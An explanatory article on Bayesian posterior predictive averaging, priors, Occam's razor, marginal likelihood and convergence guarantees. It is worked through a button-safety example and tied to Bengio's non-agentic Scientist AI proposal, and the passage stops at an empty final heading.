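# Bayesian posterior predictive inference as an ideal for safe machine learning, and whether large networks can approximate it

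## What is a Bayesian posterior predictive?

A Bayesian posterior predictive is a prediction that averages over many possible explanations of the data, giving more weight to those that fit the data well and were plausible before the data were seen. It belongs to Bayesian inference, the branch of statistics that treats probabilities as degrees of belief and revises them as evidence comes in. It is particularly attractive in machine learning because it gives a system a way to report how unsure it should be.

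Many current systems cannot reliably indicate how uncertain they are. A chatbot may answer a question that its training never covered and cite a paper that does not exist. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) describes the field's aim as a model that estimates its own confidence and in effect answers "I don't know" when a request is beyond it. Its most obvious example is medicine, where a physician has to decide whether to trust a prediction and a diagnosis without a confidence estimate offers little help.

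The worry is greater when more is at stake. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, listed "confidently wrong predictions" about harm among the things that people cannot tolerate from a future superintelligent AI. He has proposed a system called Scientist AI, which would predict and explain without pursuing goals of its own, and whose predictions are meant to approximate the posterior predictive.

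### Theories and their weights

A theory, in the sense that matters here, is a hypothesis that assigns a probability to every possible observation. "This coin is fair" is a theory, because it gives heads a probability of one half on every toss. "This coin is lucky" is not a theory until somebody spells out what tosses to expect. Before the data arrive, each theory has a weight, its prior. Once the data are in, each theory also has a likelihood, which is the probability it gave to what actually happened. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the theory's weight after the data:

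P(theory | D) = P(theory) × P(D | theory) / P(D)

D stands for the data, and the vertical bar means "given". The divisor P(D), which statisticians call the marginal likelihood, is the sum of prior times likelihood over all the theories. It is the average probability of the data under those theories, weighted by the prior. Within one family of theories, it only scales the weights so that they add up to 1.

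The prior can matter more than people expect. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of an infection test that is right 80 per cent of the time, for a disease that one person in a thousand has. A positive result raises the probability of infection only to about 0.4 per cent, because false positives far outnumber true ones.

A posterior tells a forecaster how much to believe each theory. What the forecaster usually wants is a probability for some new outcome y in some new situation x, and the posterior predictive supplies it:

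P(y | x, D) = Σ P(y | x, theory) × P(theory | D)

The sum runs over all the theories and weights each theory's prediction of y by that theory's posterior probability. If the theories form a continuum, as with a coin whose bias could be any number between 0 and 1, an integral replaces the sum. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) extends this set-up with a yes-or-no variable for harm, whose probability depends on the theory.

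### A button after three safe presses

Suppose somebody has pressed a button three times without harm and wants to know whether a fourth press would be safe. Under theory A, the button is always safe. Under theory B, each press does harm with probability 0.5, independently of the others. Under theory C, the first three presses are safe and the fourth is certain to do harm.

| Theory | Prior | Likelihood of three safe presses | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Probability of harm on the fourth press |
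|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always safe | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60000 | 0.865 | 0 |
| B: harm half the time | 0.35 | 0.125 | 0.04375 | 0.063 | 0.5 |
| C: harm on the fourth press | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05000 | 0.072 | 1 |

Theory B's likelihood is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5. The three products add up to 0.69375, which is the marginal likelihood, and dividing each product by that total gives the posteriors. The averaged probability of harm is then

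0.865 × 0 + 0.063 × 0.5 + 0.072 × 1 ≈ 0.10

Before anyone had pressed the button, the same average gave a risk of 0.225 for the fourth press, so the three safe presses are evidence of safety. The risk fell entirely because theory B lost most of its weight. Theory C's weight rose from 0.05 to 0.072 because it took a share of what B lost.

Two common shortcuts predict from a single theory instead of averaging. Maximum likelihood picks the theory that gave the data the highest probability and ignores the priors. Here A and C tie at 1, so it predicts either "no risk" or "certain harm", depending on how the tie is broken. Maximum a posteriori estimation picks the theory with the highest posterior probability, so it does use the priors. Here it picks A and predicts a probability of harm of exactly 0 instead of the 0.10 that averaging gives, a difference that matters to someone deciding whether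 to press.

The three presses did not separate A from C, because both theories gave each safe press a probability of 1. A still outweighs C by 12 to 1, as it did beforehand. More evidence of the same kind would not help. If someone pressed a thousand identical buttons three times each, all safely, theory B would have almost no weight left, but C would keep one thirteenth of the weight and the predicted risk of a fourth press would stay at about 0.077. Bengio's essay makes the same point about causal models, which specify what causes what. Even infinitely many passive observations can fit several causal models, and those models can predict different results when somebody intervenes.

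*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) criticizes standard training objectives because they don't reward a learner for spreading its belief among explanations that fit the data equally well. Putting all its belief on one of them scores just as well. The objectives therefore permit a learner to rely on a single explanation, but this argument doesn't establish how often trained systems do.

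### Chance and ignorance

The figure of 0.10 combines two kinds of uncertainty. Under theory B, harm is a matter of chance, so even someone certain that B was true could only assign it a probability of 0.5. This is aleatoric uncertainty. Uncertainty about whether A, B or C is true is epistemic, and more data could remove it. A fourth press would distinguish A from C, but it could harm someone nearby.

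The averaged number alone does not reveal the mixture. A second button, known to do harm on one press in ten purely by chance, would also get 0.10, and no amount of study would change that. The two buttons differ in the spread of the theories' predictions, which is wide for the first (0, 0.5 and 1) and zero for the second. A predictor that uses a single theory has no such spread. Its uncertainty is purely aleatoric, as *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) puts it, however uncertain its output looks.

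### Scoring a prediction

Training a predictor, or comparing two of them, requires a penalty for bad predictions. The usual one is log loss, or cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, a forecaster who gave the fourth press a 0.10 probability of harm gets a penalty of about 0.11 if the press is safe and about 2.3 if it does harm. A forecaster who used theory A alone gets no penalty if the press is safe and an infinite one if it does harm.

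Under log loss, forecasters minimize the penalty they expect by reporting exactly what they believe. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) derives this and cautions that the report is optimal only relative to the forecaster's beliefs, which may match reality badly.

KL divergence measures what a mistaken distribution costs. It is the expected extra log loss from predicting with one distribution, q, when the outcomes really follow another, p:

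KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) × log( p(y) / q(y) )

The sum runs over the possible outcomes. The result is zero when p and q agree and positive otherwise. Suppose theory B is true. On the fourth press, a forecaster who gives harm a probability of 0.10 has an expected loss of about 1.19, compared with 0.69 for a forecaster who knows that the outcome is a coin toss. The KL divergence is the difference, 0.50.

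The KL divergence also determines how quickly evidence favors the true theory over a rival. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues show in their 2024 paper that, for independent observations that follow the true theory, the logarithm of the ratio of its posterior to a rival's grows on average by the KL divergence with each observation. If the button is always safe, each press adds log 2 to this logarithm for A against B, doubling the odds in favor of A. The divergence between A and C is zero over the first three presses, so those presses don't favor A over C.

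Log loss also gives a way to quantify chance and ignorance. The averaged prediction for the fourth press has an expected log loss of 0.333 under its own probabilities, which is its entropy. If the forecaster could first learn which theory was true, the expected loss would drop to 0.044, all of it from theory B's coin toss. The difference of 0.289, or 87 per cent of the total, is usually interpreted as epistemic uncertainty. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* disputes that interpretation. The difference is the amount of information that the next observation is expected to give about which theory is true, and it is only an estimate, sometimes a very inaccurate one, of how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove.

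### What a network can be Bayesian about

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into an output, such as a probability for each possible label or next word. Training sets the weights by repeatedly feeding the network examples, computing the log loss of its outputs, and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the weights with the lowest total log loss also give the training data the highest likelihood. Training in its plain form is therefore a search for maximum likelihood, and it ends with one setting of the weights. Large language models are first trained this way to predict the next piece of text. A further phase then rewards the responses that people prefer, as 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation,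 explains in an interview with Bengio.

When researchers ask whether such a network is Bayesian, they may have any of three things in mind.

The theories may be settings of the network's own weights, since each setting assigns probabilities to outputs. A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior over settings and uses the training data to get a posterior. Its prediction is an average over the settings, estimated in practice by drawing a number of them from the posterior, running the network with each, and taking the mean of the outputs. Two settings that agree about a button's first three presses can disagree about the fourth, and the average reflects the disagreement. But Agostinelli, Aitchison and colleagues write in *Handbook of Bayesian Deep Learning* that for models with millions or billions of weights, "none of the classical guarantees or algorithms apply unmodified".

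They may instead mean the hidden task behind the examples in the network's input. Language models can pick up a task from a few worked examples in the text they receive, with no change to their weights, and the name for this is in-context learning. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) writes out what a Bayesian version would compute, with Z for the unknown task and C for the examples so far:

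P(y | x, C) = ∫ P(y | x, Z) × P(Z | C) dZ

This is again the posterior predictive, with tasks in place of theories. A network with a single fixed setting of its weights could produce it, as the button example shows. Suppose a network is trained on records of presses from 10,000 buttons, of which 6,000 follow theory A, 3,500 follow B and 500 follow C. About 6,940 of the buttons do no harm in the first three presses, and about 720 of those do harm on the fourth. For the input "safe, safe, safe", the predicted probability of harm with the lowest log loss is therefore 720 divided by 6,940, or about 0.10. The network doesn't need to be given a prior or Bayes' rule, because the mix of buttons in the training records serves as the prior. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* describes this as a drawback, because it leaves the user no direct control over the balance between prior and likelihood.

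Bengio's proposal concerns explicit theories of the world. His first post on the idea, *AI Scientists* (2023), describes one network that generates theories in proportion to their posterior probability and another that answers questions with the average over them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses statements in ordinary language. Given a statement and a context, the network estimates the posterior probability that the statement is true. The aim is amortised inference, which means training a network once so that it can answer such queries quickly afterwards. The weights can again be a single fixed setting, as long as the output comes close to the posterior. The posterior itself can be wrong if the data are too few, the prior is bad, or no theory under consideration is true, which statisticians call misspecification.

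The literature does not always distinguish these meanings. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reviews work on in-context learning alongside work that treats training as a way of sampling weights from a posterior, both under the question of whether deep neural networks are Bayesian predictors. But a network that succeeds in one sense may fail in another. It could give exactly the right average for buttons like those in its training records and still be badly overconfident about whether a new drug is safe.

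## Why does averaging over theories favour simpler explanations?

The three safe presses of the button were not evidence against theory C, which predicted harm on the fourth. Theory C stayed improbable only because its prior was low, and that prior was chosen arbitrarily for the example. Anyone who uses the posterior predictive in practice has to justify their choice of priors. A common answer is that simpler theories should have higher priors. Many statisticians add that Bayes' rule favors simpler theories even when the priors are equal.

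*Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) compares these two mechanisms. People often confuse them because both are called Occam's razor, the maxim of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, but they work differently and fail in different cases.

### A prior that counts bits

Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed basing priors on length. He imagined a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, and based the prior probability of a sequence of symbols on the lengths of the inputs that make the machine produce it. Applied to theories, the idea is to write each one as a string of bits in some fixed language and to halve its prior for every extra bit:

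P(theory) ∝ 2^(−L)

Suppose a theory's prior probability is proportional to 2^-L, where L is its length in bits. If two theories fit the data equally well and one is 10 bits shorter, the shorter one has 2^10, or 1,024, times the posterior probability of the other. Bengio and colleagues adopt a prior of this kind for Scientist AI. They set no upper limit on length, so a long theory can still end up more probable than a shorter one if the data support it strongly enough.

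Each extra bit doubles the number of possible strings, so a prior that gave every string the same weight would add up to infinity. Halving the weight for each extra bit keeps the total finite, provided that no complete theory is the beginning of another. Some decline is unavoidable under any prior, because at most a thousand theories can each have a prior above one in a thousand. When there are infinitely many theories, nearly all the long ones must therefore have very little weight.

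The length prior also penalises theories that just restate the data. Suppose somebody tosses a coin ten times and then proposes that this exact sequence was bound to come up. The theory gives the data a probability of 1, against 1/1,024 for a fair coin. But stating it means writing out the ten tosses, which takes about ten bits unless they follow a pattern, and ten bits reduce the prior by a factor of 1,024. That cancels the gain from fitting the data, and the rest of the statement reduces the prior further. If all ten tosses were heads, the much shorter theory that the coin always lands heads would fit the data equally well and would end up more probable than the fair-coin theory.

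### Short in which language?

A theory's length depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a one-letter word for "safe three times, then harmful", theory C would be among the shortest theories. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that an equation can be simple in one coordinate system and complicated in another, so a prior reflects background knowledge and assumptions about which structures are natural.

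The standard defense is the invariance theorem. Let K_U(x) be the length of the shortest description of x in a language U, and K_V(x) the same for a language V. If both languages can express any computation, there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x.

This holds because a program written in U can translate V. Putting that program in front of any description in V turns it into a description in U. The same works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer translator, which does not depend on x. A change of language can therefore multiply or divide a theory's weight (before the weights are scaled to add up to 1) by at most 2^c. It can change the odds between two theories by at most 2^(2c), which sufficiently strong evidence will outweigh.

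The theorem allows c to be large. A translator of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, can change a single theory's weight by a factor of roughly 10^30. With a few hundred observations, the choice of language could therefore determine the answer. More data help only if the competing theories predict them differently. Theories A and C make the same predictions for three-press records, so no number of those records will change the odds that the language sets between them.

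Solomonoff discussed how much his results depended on the choice of machine but offered few rigorous results. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of language "an important question" but do not settle it.

### Simplicity with equal priors

The second mechanism needs no preference for short theories. Take two accounts of a coin and give them equal priors. On the first account, the coin is fair. On the second, it has some fixed probability θ of landing heads, and every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible beforehand. The second account is a family of theories, and its marginal likelihood is the average of the probabilities that its members give to the data. For one particular sequence of n tosses with h heads, the two accounts give

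fair: (1/2)^n

unknown bias: ∫ θ^h (1 − θ)^(n−h) dθ = h! (n − h)! / (n + 1)!

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. For ten tosses the results are as follows.

| Heads in ten tosses | Probability of the sequence, fair coin | Probability of the sequence, unknown bias | Account that the data favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/1,024 | 1/2,772 | fair, 2.7 to 1 |
| 7 | 1/1,024 | 1/1,320 | fair, 1.3 to 1 |
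| 8 | 1/1,024 | 1/495 | unknown bias, 2.1 to 1 |
| 9 | 1/1,024 | 1/110 | unknown bias, 9.3 to 1 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1/11 | unknown bias, 93 to 1 |

Each account has a total probability of 1 to distribute over the 1,024 possible sequences. The flexible account puts a large share on lopsided sequences, including one eleventh on ten heads in a row, which leaves less for balanced ones. It fits five heads in ten exactly as well as the fair coin does when θ is 0.5, but it gives that result a lower probability when averaged over all values of θ. The fair coin's advantage grows with more evidence of the same kind, and 50 heads in 100 tosses favours it by about 8 to 1.

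MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, applies the argument to the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. One explanation is "add 4 each time". Another is a cubic formula with fractional coefficients, which also reproduces the four numbers but predicts that the next will be −19.9. MacKay compares the families these rules belong to, "add some whole number" and "apply some cubic". He lets the starting number and the added number each range from −50 to 50, and the coefficients range over a large set of fractions. The first family gives the sequence a probability of about 1 in 10,000, and the second about 2.5 in a trillion. With equal priors, the odds are about forty million to one for the simple rule. He acknowledges that this figure depends on the ranges he chose.

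Bayesian averaging combines the predictions of both accounts instead of choosing between them. After nine heads in ten tosses, the unknown-bias account has a posterior probability of 0.90. It gives heads on the next toss a probability of 0.83, while the fair account gives 0.50. The average, weighted by posterior probability, is 0.80.

### The Occam factor

MacKay splits the marginal likelihood of a family into two terms:

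marginal likelihood ≈ best-fit likelihood × Occam factor

The best-fit likelihood is the probability that the family gives to the data when its adjustable numbers, or parameters, take their most probable values. The Occam factor is a number below 1 that measures how much the data narrowed down those parameters. For one parameter with a flat prior, it is the width of the parameter's plausible range after seeing the data divided by the width before. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith and Le, 2017) describes it as the fraction of the prior parameter space that is consistent with the data. If a family fits the data only when a parameter has a very precise value, that fraction is tiny.

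For nine heads in ten tosses, the best member of the unknown-bias family has θ = 0.9 and gives the sequence a probability of 0.0387, almost 40 times what the fair coin gives. The average over all values of θ is only 0.0091, so the Occam factor is 0.0091/0.0387, or 0.23, which cuts the family's advantage from 40 to 9.3. For five heads, the best member is no better than the fair coin, so the Occam factor of 0.37 alone produces the odds of 2.7 to 1 for the fair coin, which has no parameter to adjust and so no penalty.

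Measured in bits, the better fit at nine heads adds 5.3 and the Occam factor subtracts 2.1, which leaves 3.2 bits, or 9.3 to 1. MacKay relates this to sending the data as a two-part message, first the parameters and then whatever they leave unexplained. If the sender states the parameters only as precisely as is worthwhile, the length of the first part is about the number of bits the Occam factor subtracts. So the second mechanism also penalises description length, but only the length needed to locate a parameter within a range that the family allowed in advance.

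That makes the number of parameters a poor guide to complexity. In *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), an exchange with the statistician Andrew Gelman, MacKay gives the example of a curve with infinitely many parameters and one more setting that controls how wiggly it is. Wigglier curves would fit the data better, but the posterior peaks at a moderate setting.

The Occam factor does not penalise theories without free parameters, however contrived they are. Theory C has none, and neither does the claim that one exact sequence of tosses was inevitable. Each has an Occam factor of 1, so only its prior can keep its posterior probability low.

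### Does the marginal likelihood pick the better predictor?

The width of a family's prior directly affects the result, and that width is often a guess. *It's all in your head* (Fowlie, 2026) compares a quadratic and a cubic law for the position of a falling object, using four measurements that suit the quadratic. The measurements favor the quadratic by about 120 to 1. Most of that comes from the third measurement, which contributes a factor of 18, because the first two had roughly fixed the quadratic's two parameters while the cubic still allowed a wide range of positions.

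Fowlie gave the cubic coefficient a prior with a spread of 50 m/s³. If the spread is far below 1 m/s³, the two laws make nearly the same predictions and the preference for the simpler law disappears. A small spread would suit someone testing whether gravity changes over time, and a large one someone studying a fluttering sheet of paper. *Scalable Simulation-Based Model Inference with Test-Time Complexity Control* (2026) makes the general point that the prior defines the kind of complexity the marginal likelihood penalizes, and that kind may be wrong for the task.

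In a small experiment, Smith and Le found that a high marginal likelihood went with accurate predictions on new data. They trained a linear classifier with 784 weights and a bias term on 800 images of handwritten zeros and ones, and varied how tightly the prior held the weights near zero. The marginal likelihood, which they estimated from the training images alone, was highest at the same tightness that gave the lowest log loss on 10,000 test images. They then randomized the labels. With a loose prior the classifier memorized the training set, but at every setting its marginal likelihood was lower than that of a model that guesses each label with equal probability.

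In *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) constructed an example where the marginal likelihood favoured the wrong model. They generated 100 noisy data points from a sum of waves with nine frequencies, then compared a model that had all nine with a model that had only three. The larger model fitted the true curve much better, but its log marginal likelihood was 28.9, compared with 53.8 for the smaller one. In natural logarithms, that difference means odds of more than ten billion to one for the smaller model. The larger model predicted better after about 50 points, but the marginal likelihood did not favour it until there were 297.

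The delay has a simple cause. The marginal likelihood is the product of a family's predictions for each data point given all the earlier ones:

P(D) = P(d₁) × P(d₂ | d₁) × P(d₃ | d₁, d₂) × …

The larger model's poor early predictions, made when it had learned almost nothing, count as much as its later ones. The prior made those early predictions worse than necessary because it gave waves the same expected size at every frequency, whereas the real waves shrank as the frequency rose. When Lotfi and colleagues gave the nine-frequency model a prior that matched this pattern, it predicted well with both small and large amounts of data.

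Averaging would not have corrected the forecast. The marginal likelihood sets each family's weight in the average, so at 100 points the three-frequency model would have had nearly all the weight.

Lotfi and colleagues also compared 25 image-recognition networks. The marginal likelihood ranked them roughly by test accuracy when the prior on the weights was tight, and in the opposite order when the prior was loose. This is weaker evidence against the marginal likelihood itself, because nobody can compute it exactly for such networks. Lotfi and colleagues used an approximation that considers only one peak of the posterior and heavily penalizes large numbers of parameters.

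Their partial remedy is to drop the early terms of the product and score a family only on the later predictions. Kirsch (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, objects that Occam's razor gives no basis for choosing between such criteria, because it does not specify how to combine many data points into one score. A longer reply, ICLR Blogposts' *On Bayesian Model Selection*, shows that the remedy is close to cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from training. It also reports a regression with 64 input variables and three competing priors. The marginal likelihood failed to identify the best prior, and the version without early terms identified it only after 400 of the 500 data points. The criteria agree in the limit of unlimited data, but reaching agreement may take far more data than anyone has for a large network.

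### Are simpler theories truer, or only safer bets?

Harold Jeffreys, who began the modern Bayesian discussion, held that scientists choose the simplest law because it is the most likely to predict correctly. Fowlie recounts that in 1921 Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch deliberately chose priors that favored simpler laws. On this view, a simpler theory is more probable before any data arrive, which amounts to a belief about the world.

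MacKay and the statistician Radford Neal reject adding a preference for simplicity by hand. Neal wrote that Bayesians can ignore Occam's razor, since whatever is valid in it will apply automatically. MacKay told Gelman that anyone who biases a model toward simplicity for some arbitrary reason is "deluded and dangerous". In their view, a simpler theory gains probability only because it made a riskier prediction that came true. But their approach also relies on assumptions in the prior. Equal priors for "fair" and "unknown bias" put as much weight on one exact value of θ as on all the others together, and someone who doubts that any real coin is perfectly fair has no reason to accept that.

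The philosopher Malcolm Forster raised a logical difficulty known as the sub-family problem. A fair coin is one of the coins with a bias between 0 and 1, so "the bias is exactly 0.5" cannot be more probable than "the bias is somewhere between 0 and 1". This seems to prevent the simpler family from ever being the more probable one. In the coin example, however, a uniform prior gives any single value of θ zero probability, so the comparison is between a fair coin and one that is biased to an unknown degree. Those hypotheses exclude each other, so either can be more probable. Dowe, Gardner and Oppy defend the Bayesian treatment of simplicity against Forster, using message lengths much like MacKay's.

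The rival view is that simplicity improves predictions whether or not the simple theory is true. It is associated with Akaike's criterion, which estimates accuracy on new data by subtracting the number of parameters from the logarithm of the best-fit likelihood. Suppose a coin lands heads 52 per cent of the time. Assuming the coin is fair gives an error of 0.02 in the estimated probability of heads, while using the frequency in ten tosses typically gives an error of about 0.16. The false theory therefore predicts better on average until there are many more tosses.

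Some scientists distrust the preference for simpler explanations. Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, warned that in biology Occam's razor "can be a very dangerous implement". Gelman prefers to keep every term in a model and shrink the doubtful ones toward zero.

Predictive accuracy is a good reason to favour simpler theories where forecasts can be checked. It can't help us choose between theories A and C, because they make identical predictions until the press that matters. Confidence in A has to rest on a belief that buttons that behave as A predicts are more common than buttons that behave as C predicts, and neither the coin calculation nor the invariance theorem justifies that belief.

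### Theories that are too expensive to use

Bengio and colleagues describe another pressure on theories, which comes from limited computing power. To weigh a theory, Scientist AI needs its likelihood. A theory about the world usually involves many unobserved things, and computing the likelihood exactly would require summing over all the ways those things could have been, so a neural network has to estimate it instead.

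A network will probably underestimate how well a theory predicted the data if the theory takes a lot of computation to work with. Such theories are often highly detailed and give high probability to only a few possible observations. A network with too little computing power will fail to work out which observations those are, so its estimate will be too low. The theory's approximate posterior then falls even if its exact posterior is high. An underestimate by a factor of 1,024 lowers the approximate posterior as much as ten extra bits of length would.

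The equations of quantum physics, for example, are brief and general, and simulations based on them can predict the behavior of small systems. For large molecules the calculation becomes infeasible, but chemistry's rougher rules give usable answers. An approximate posterior would therefore give the most weight to chemical rules for questions about large molecules, and to concepts from biology for questions about still larger systems.

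This penalty can oppose the length prior, since the equations of quantum physics take few bits to state but an enormous amount of computation to apply. That helps in everyday chemistry, where a theory that is easier to compute is accurate enough. It is a problem if only the harder theory predicts a rare disaster, because the approximate average would then give that disaster too little weight. The penalty is a theoretical prediction about how an approximation would behave, and no experiment has tested it yet.

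## In what sense is the averaged prediction the best one, and when does that fail?

Averaging the theories' predictions gives a forecaster the lowest expected log loss of any method, as long as the expectation is calculated with the same prior over theories that the average uses. A stronger guarantee limits how much the forecaster can lose under whichever theory is true, but it requires the true theory to be on the forecaster's list. If it isn't, the average can settle on a poor forecast no matter how much data arrives.

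### Best by the forecaster's own prior

The statistician John Aitchison published the basic result in 1975, as George, Liang and Xu (2012), in *From Minimax Shrinkage Estimation to Minimax Shrinkage Prediction*, recount. To prove it, imagine that nature draws a theory at random from the prior and uses it to generate the data D and then the next outcome y. Someone who has seen D, but not the theory, should expect y with probability P(y | D), which is the posterior predictive. Let q(y | D) be any rival forecast. Its expected log loss, given D, is

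−Σ P(y | D) log q(y | D) = −Σ P(y | D) log P(y | D) + KL( P(· | D) ‖ q(· | D) )

The first term on the right does not depend on q, and the KL divergence is zero only if q equals the posterior predictive. The average is therefore the best forecast for every possible D, and so also the best overall.

For the fourth press of the button, the averaged forecast has an expected log loss of 0.333, which is lower than the 0.356 for a forecast of 0.05 and the 0.367 for a forecast of 0.20.

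A rival can still do better than the average under one particular theory. Someone who relied on A alone, for example, loses nothing if A is true. But in some problems, averaging beats maximum likelihood whatever the truth is. Suppose we measure an unknown quantity once, with normally distributed noise of known size, and want to forecast a second measurement. The maximum likelihood forecast is a bell curve centered on the first measurement, with the variance of the noise. Averaging under a flat prior gives the same center but twice the variance, because the first measurement was off by some unknown amount. The expected KL divergence from the truth is 0.5 for the maximum likelihood forecast and 0.35 for the averaged one, whatever the unknown quantity is.

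The advantage of averaging shrinks with more data. After 100 measurements, the two forecasts differ by about half a per cent in expected KL divergence. *Asymptotically minimax Bayes predictive densities* (2007) finds the same pattern more generally. For both averaged and single-theory forecasts, the leading term of the error is the number of parameters divided by twice the number of observations.

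George and colleagues describe a 2001 result by Fumiyasu Komaki showing that, with three or more unknown quantities, a prior that pulls the estimates toward a chosen point gives better forecasts than the flat prior, again whatever the true values are.

### A limit on total loss

Let w be the prior of the true theory. The marginal likelihood P(D) is a sum over all the theories, one of its terms is w times the probability that the true theory gave to the data, and no term is negative. So

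P(D) ≥ w × P(D | true theory)

−ln P(D) ≤ −ln P(D | true theory) + ln(1/w)

P(D) is the product of the probabilities the forecaster assigned to each observation in turn, so −ln P(D) is the forecaster's total log loss. However long the sequence runs, this loss exceeds that of someone who knew the true hypothesis from the start by at most ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight on that hypothesis. Hutter (2007) stresses in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* that the observations do not have to be independent.

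The inequality holds for every sequence of data, so it holds in expectation too. *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* shows that the expected excess is the sum, over all observations, of the expected KL divergence between the true prediction and the averaged one. Because this sum is finite, its nonnegative terms must shrink toward zero, so the averaged predictions must approach the true ones.

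In the button example, suppose theory C is true. Its prior is 0.05, so the total excess loss can never exceed ln 20, or about 3.0 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). The actual loss over the four presses is 2.63 nats, of which 2.27 come from the fourth. The bound limits the total, but nearly all of it can still come from the one press that does the harm. The bound also limits the number of bad predictions. Each time the forecaster gives less than half its probability to an outcome that is certain under C, the loss is more than 0.69 nats, so this can happen at most four times.

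Good probabilities should lead to good decisions, and Hutter proves a version of this. If each decision has a loss between 0 and 1, the square root of the forecaster's total expected loss exceeds the same quantity for someone who knows the truth by at most √(2 ln(1/w)), which is 2.45 for w = 0.05. The forecaster's expected loss is then at most 155 if the informed person's is 100, and at most about 10,500 if it is 10,000. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* shows that no other predictor can have significantly smaller bounds.

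The bound needs a correction for a continuous family, because any single value of a coin's bias, for example, has a prior probability of zero. The expected excess then grows without limit, but only logarithmically with the number of observations. With a uniform prior over biases and a fair coin, the expected excess is about 1.6 nats after 100 tosses and 3.9 after 10,000.

Under Solomonoff's length prior, the bound depends on how simple the true theory is. A theory that takes L bits to write down has weight w = 2^(−L), so ln(1/w) is about 0.69 × L, and the bound for a 1,000-bit theory is about 693 nats. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the form that Solomonoff proved in 1978. For any true theory that a computer could run, the expected total of the squared errors in the predicted probabilities is at most K ln 2 plus a constant, where K is the length of the theory's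 shortest description. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), which studies learned versions of such predictors, notes that the total squared error is never larger than the total KL divergence, so any bound on the KL divergence also applies to the squared error. Solomonoff regarded his predictor as a kind of "gold standard" for induction, even though no computer can calculate it exactly.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a related theorem in 1962, on the merging of opinions. If one forecaster uses the true theory, and another uses an average that gives positive probability to every event the true theory does, then with probability 1 their forecasts for the whole remaining future converge. An average that includes the true theory meets this condition because P(D) ≥ w × P(D | true theory). Two people with different priors will therefore come to agree if both gave the true theory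 some weight. Unlike the mixture bound, the theorem doesn't limit the errors they make along the way. Neither result applies to events that nobody observes, such as a fourth press when everyone stops after three.

### Does the posterior find the true theory?

A forecaster can predict well without learning which theory is true. Bengio and colleagues need it to learn the true theory for their bounds on harm, and they state conditions under which it does. The observations must be independent draws from one distribution. The theories must be countable, meaning they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and no two may make identical predictions. The true theory must have a prior above zero. Then, with probability 1, the true theory's posterior approaches 1, which statisticians call posterior consistency, and from some point on that theory is always the most probable.

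The proof uses a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949. If someone draws a theory from the prior and generates data from that theory, the posterior converges on it with probability 1. The theories for which convergence fails must therefore have a combined prior of zero, so in a countable list, convergence holds for every theory with a positive prior. The argument does not establish how much data is enough.

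When two theories make the same predictions, the odds between them stay at their prior value, as with A and C over three presses. Learning can also stall when the observations do not all follow one distribution. Bengio and colleagues construct a case with two theories that disagree only about the first observation. Suppose the true theory gives heads on the first toss a probability of 0.1, its rival gives heads a probability of 1, and both treat all later tosses as fair. With equal priors, a first toss of heads cuts the true theory's posterior to 1/11, and no later toss can raise it. This does not make the forecasts worse, because the theories agree about all later tosses.

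A weaker guarantee still holds in such cases. For any small number δ, the true theory's posterior has a probability of at least 1 − δ of never falling below δ times its prior. If theory C is true, for example, its posterior has at least a 99 per cent chance of staying above 0.0005 for ever. This is because one divided by the true theory's posterior never rises in expectation. Bengio and colleagues compare this quantity to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. The chance that such a price ever grows a hundredfold is at most one in a hundred.

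Uncountable families are harder, because Doob's exceptional theories can have a combined prior of zero and still include the truth. In families with a fixed number of parameters, the posterior usually narrows around the true values. Under standard smoothness conditions, its spread shrinks like one over the square root of the number of observations. David Freedman showed in the 1960s, and again with Persi Diaconis in 1986, that in richer families the posterior may converge on a wrong answer, or not converge at all, even when the prior gives positive weight to every neighborhood of the truth.

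Bayesian inference can produce false certainty when the true theory is not among those considered. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) describe a fair coin and a forecaster who considers only two theories, that the probability of heads is 0.2 or that it is 0.8. The two theories are equally wrong, but 55 heads in 100 tosses, an unremarkable result, gives odds of about a million to one for 0.8. Bengio and colleagues show that in a case like this the posterior swings forever between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other.

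### When every theory is wrong

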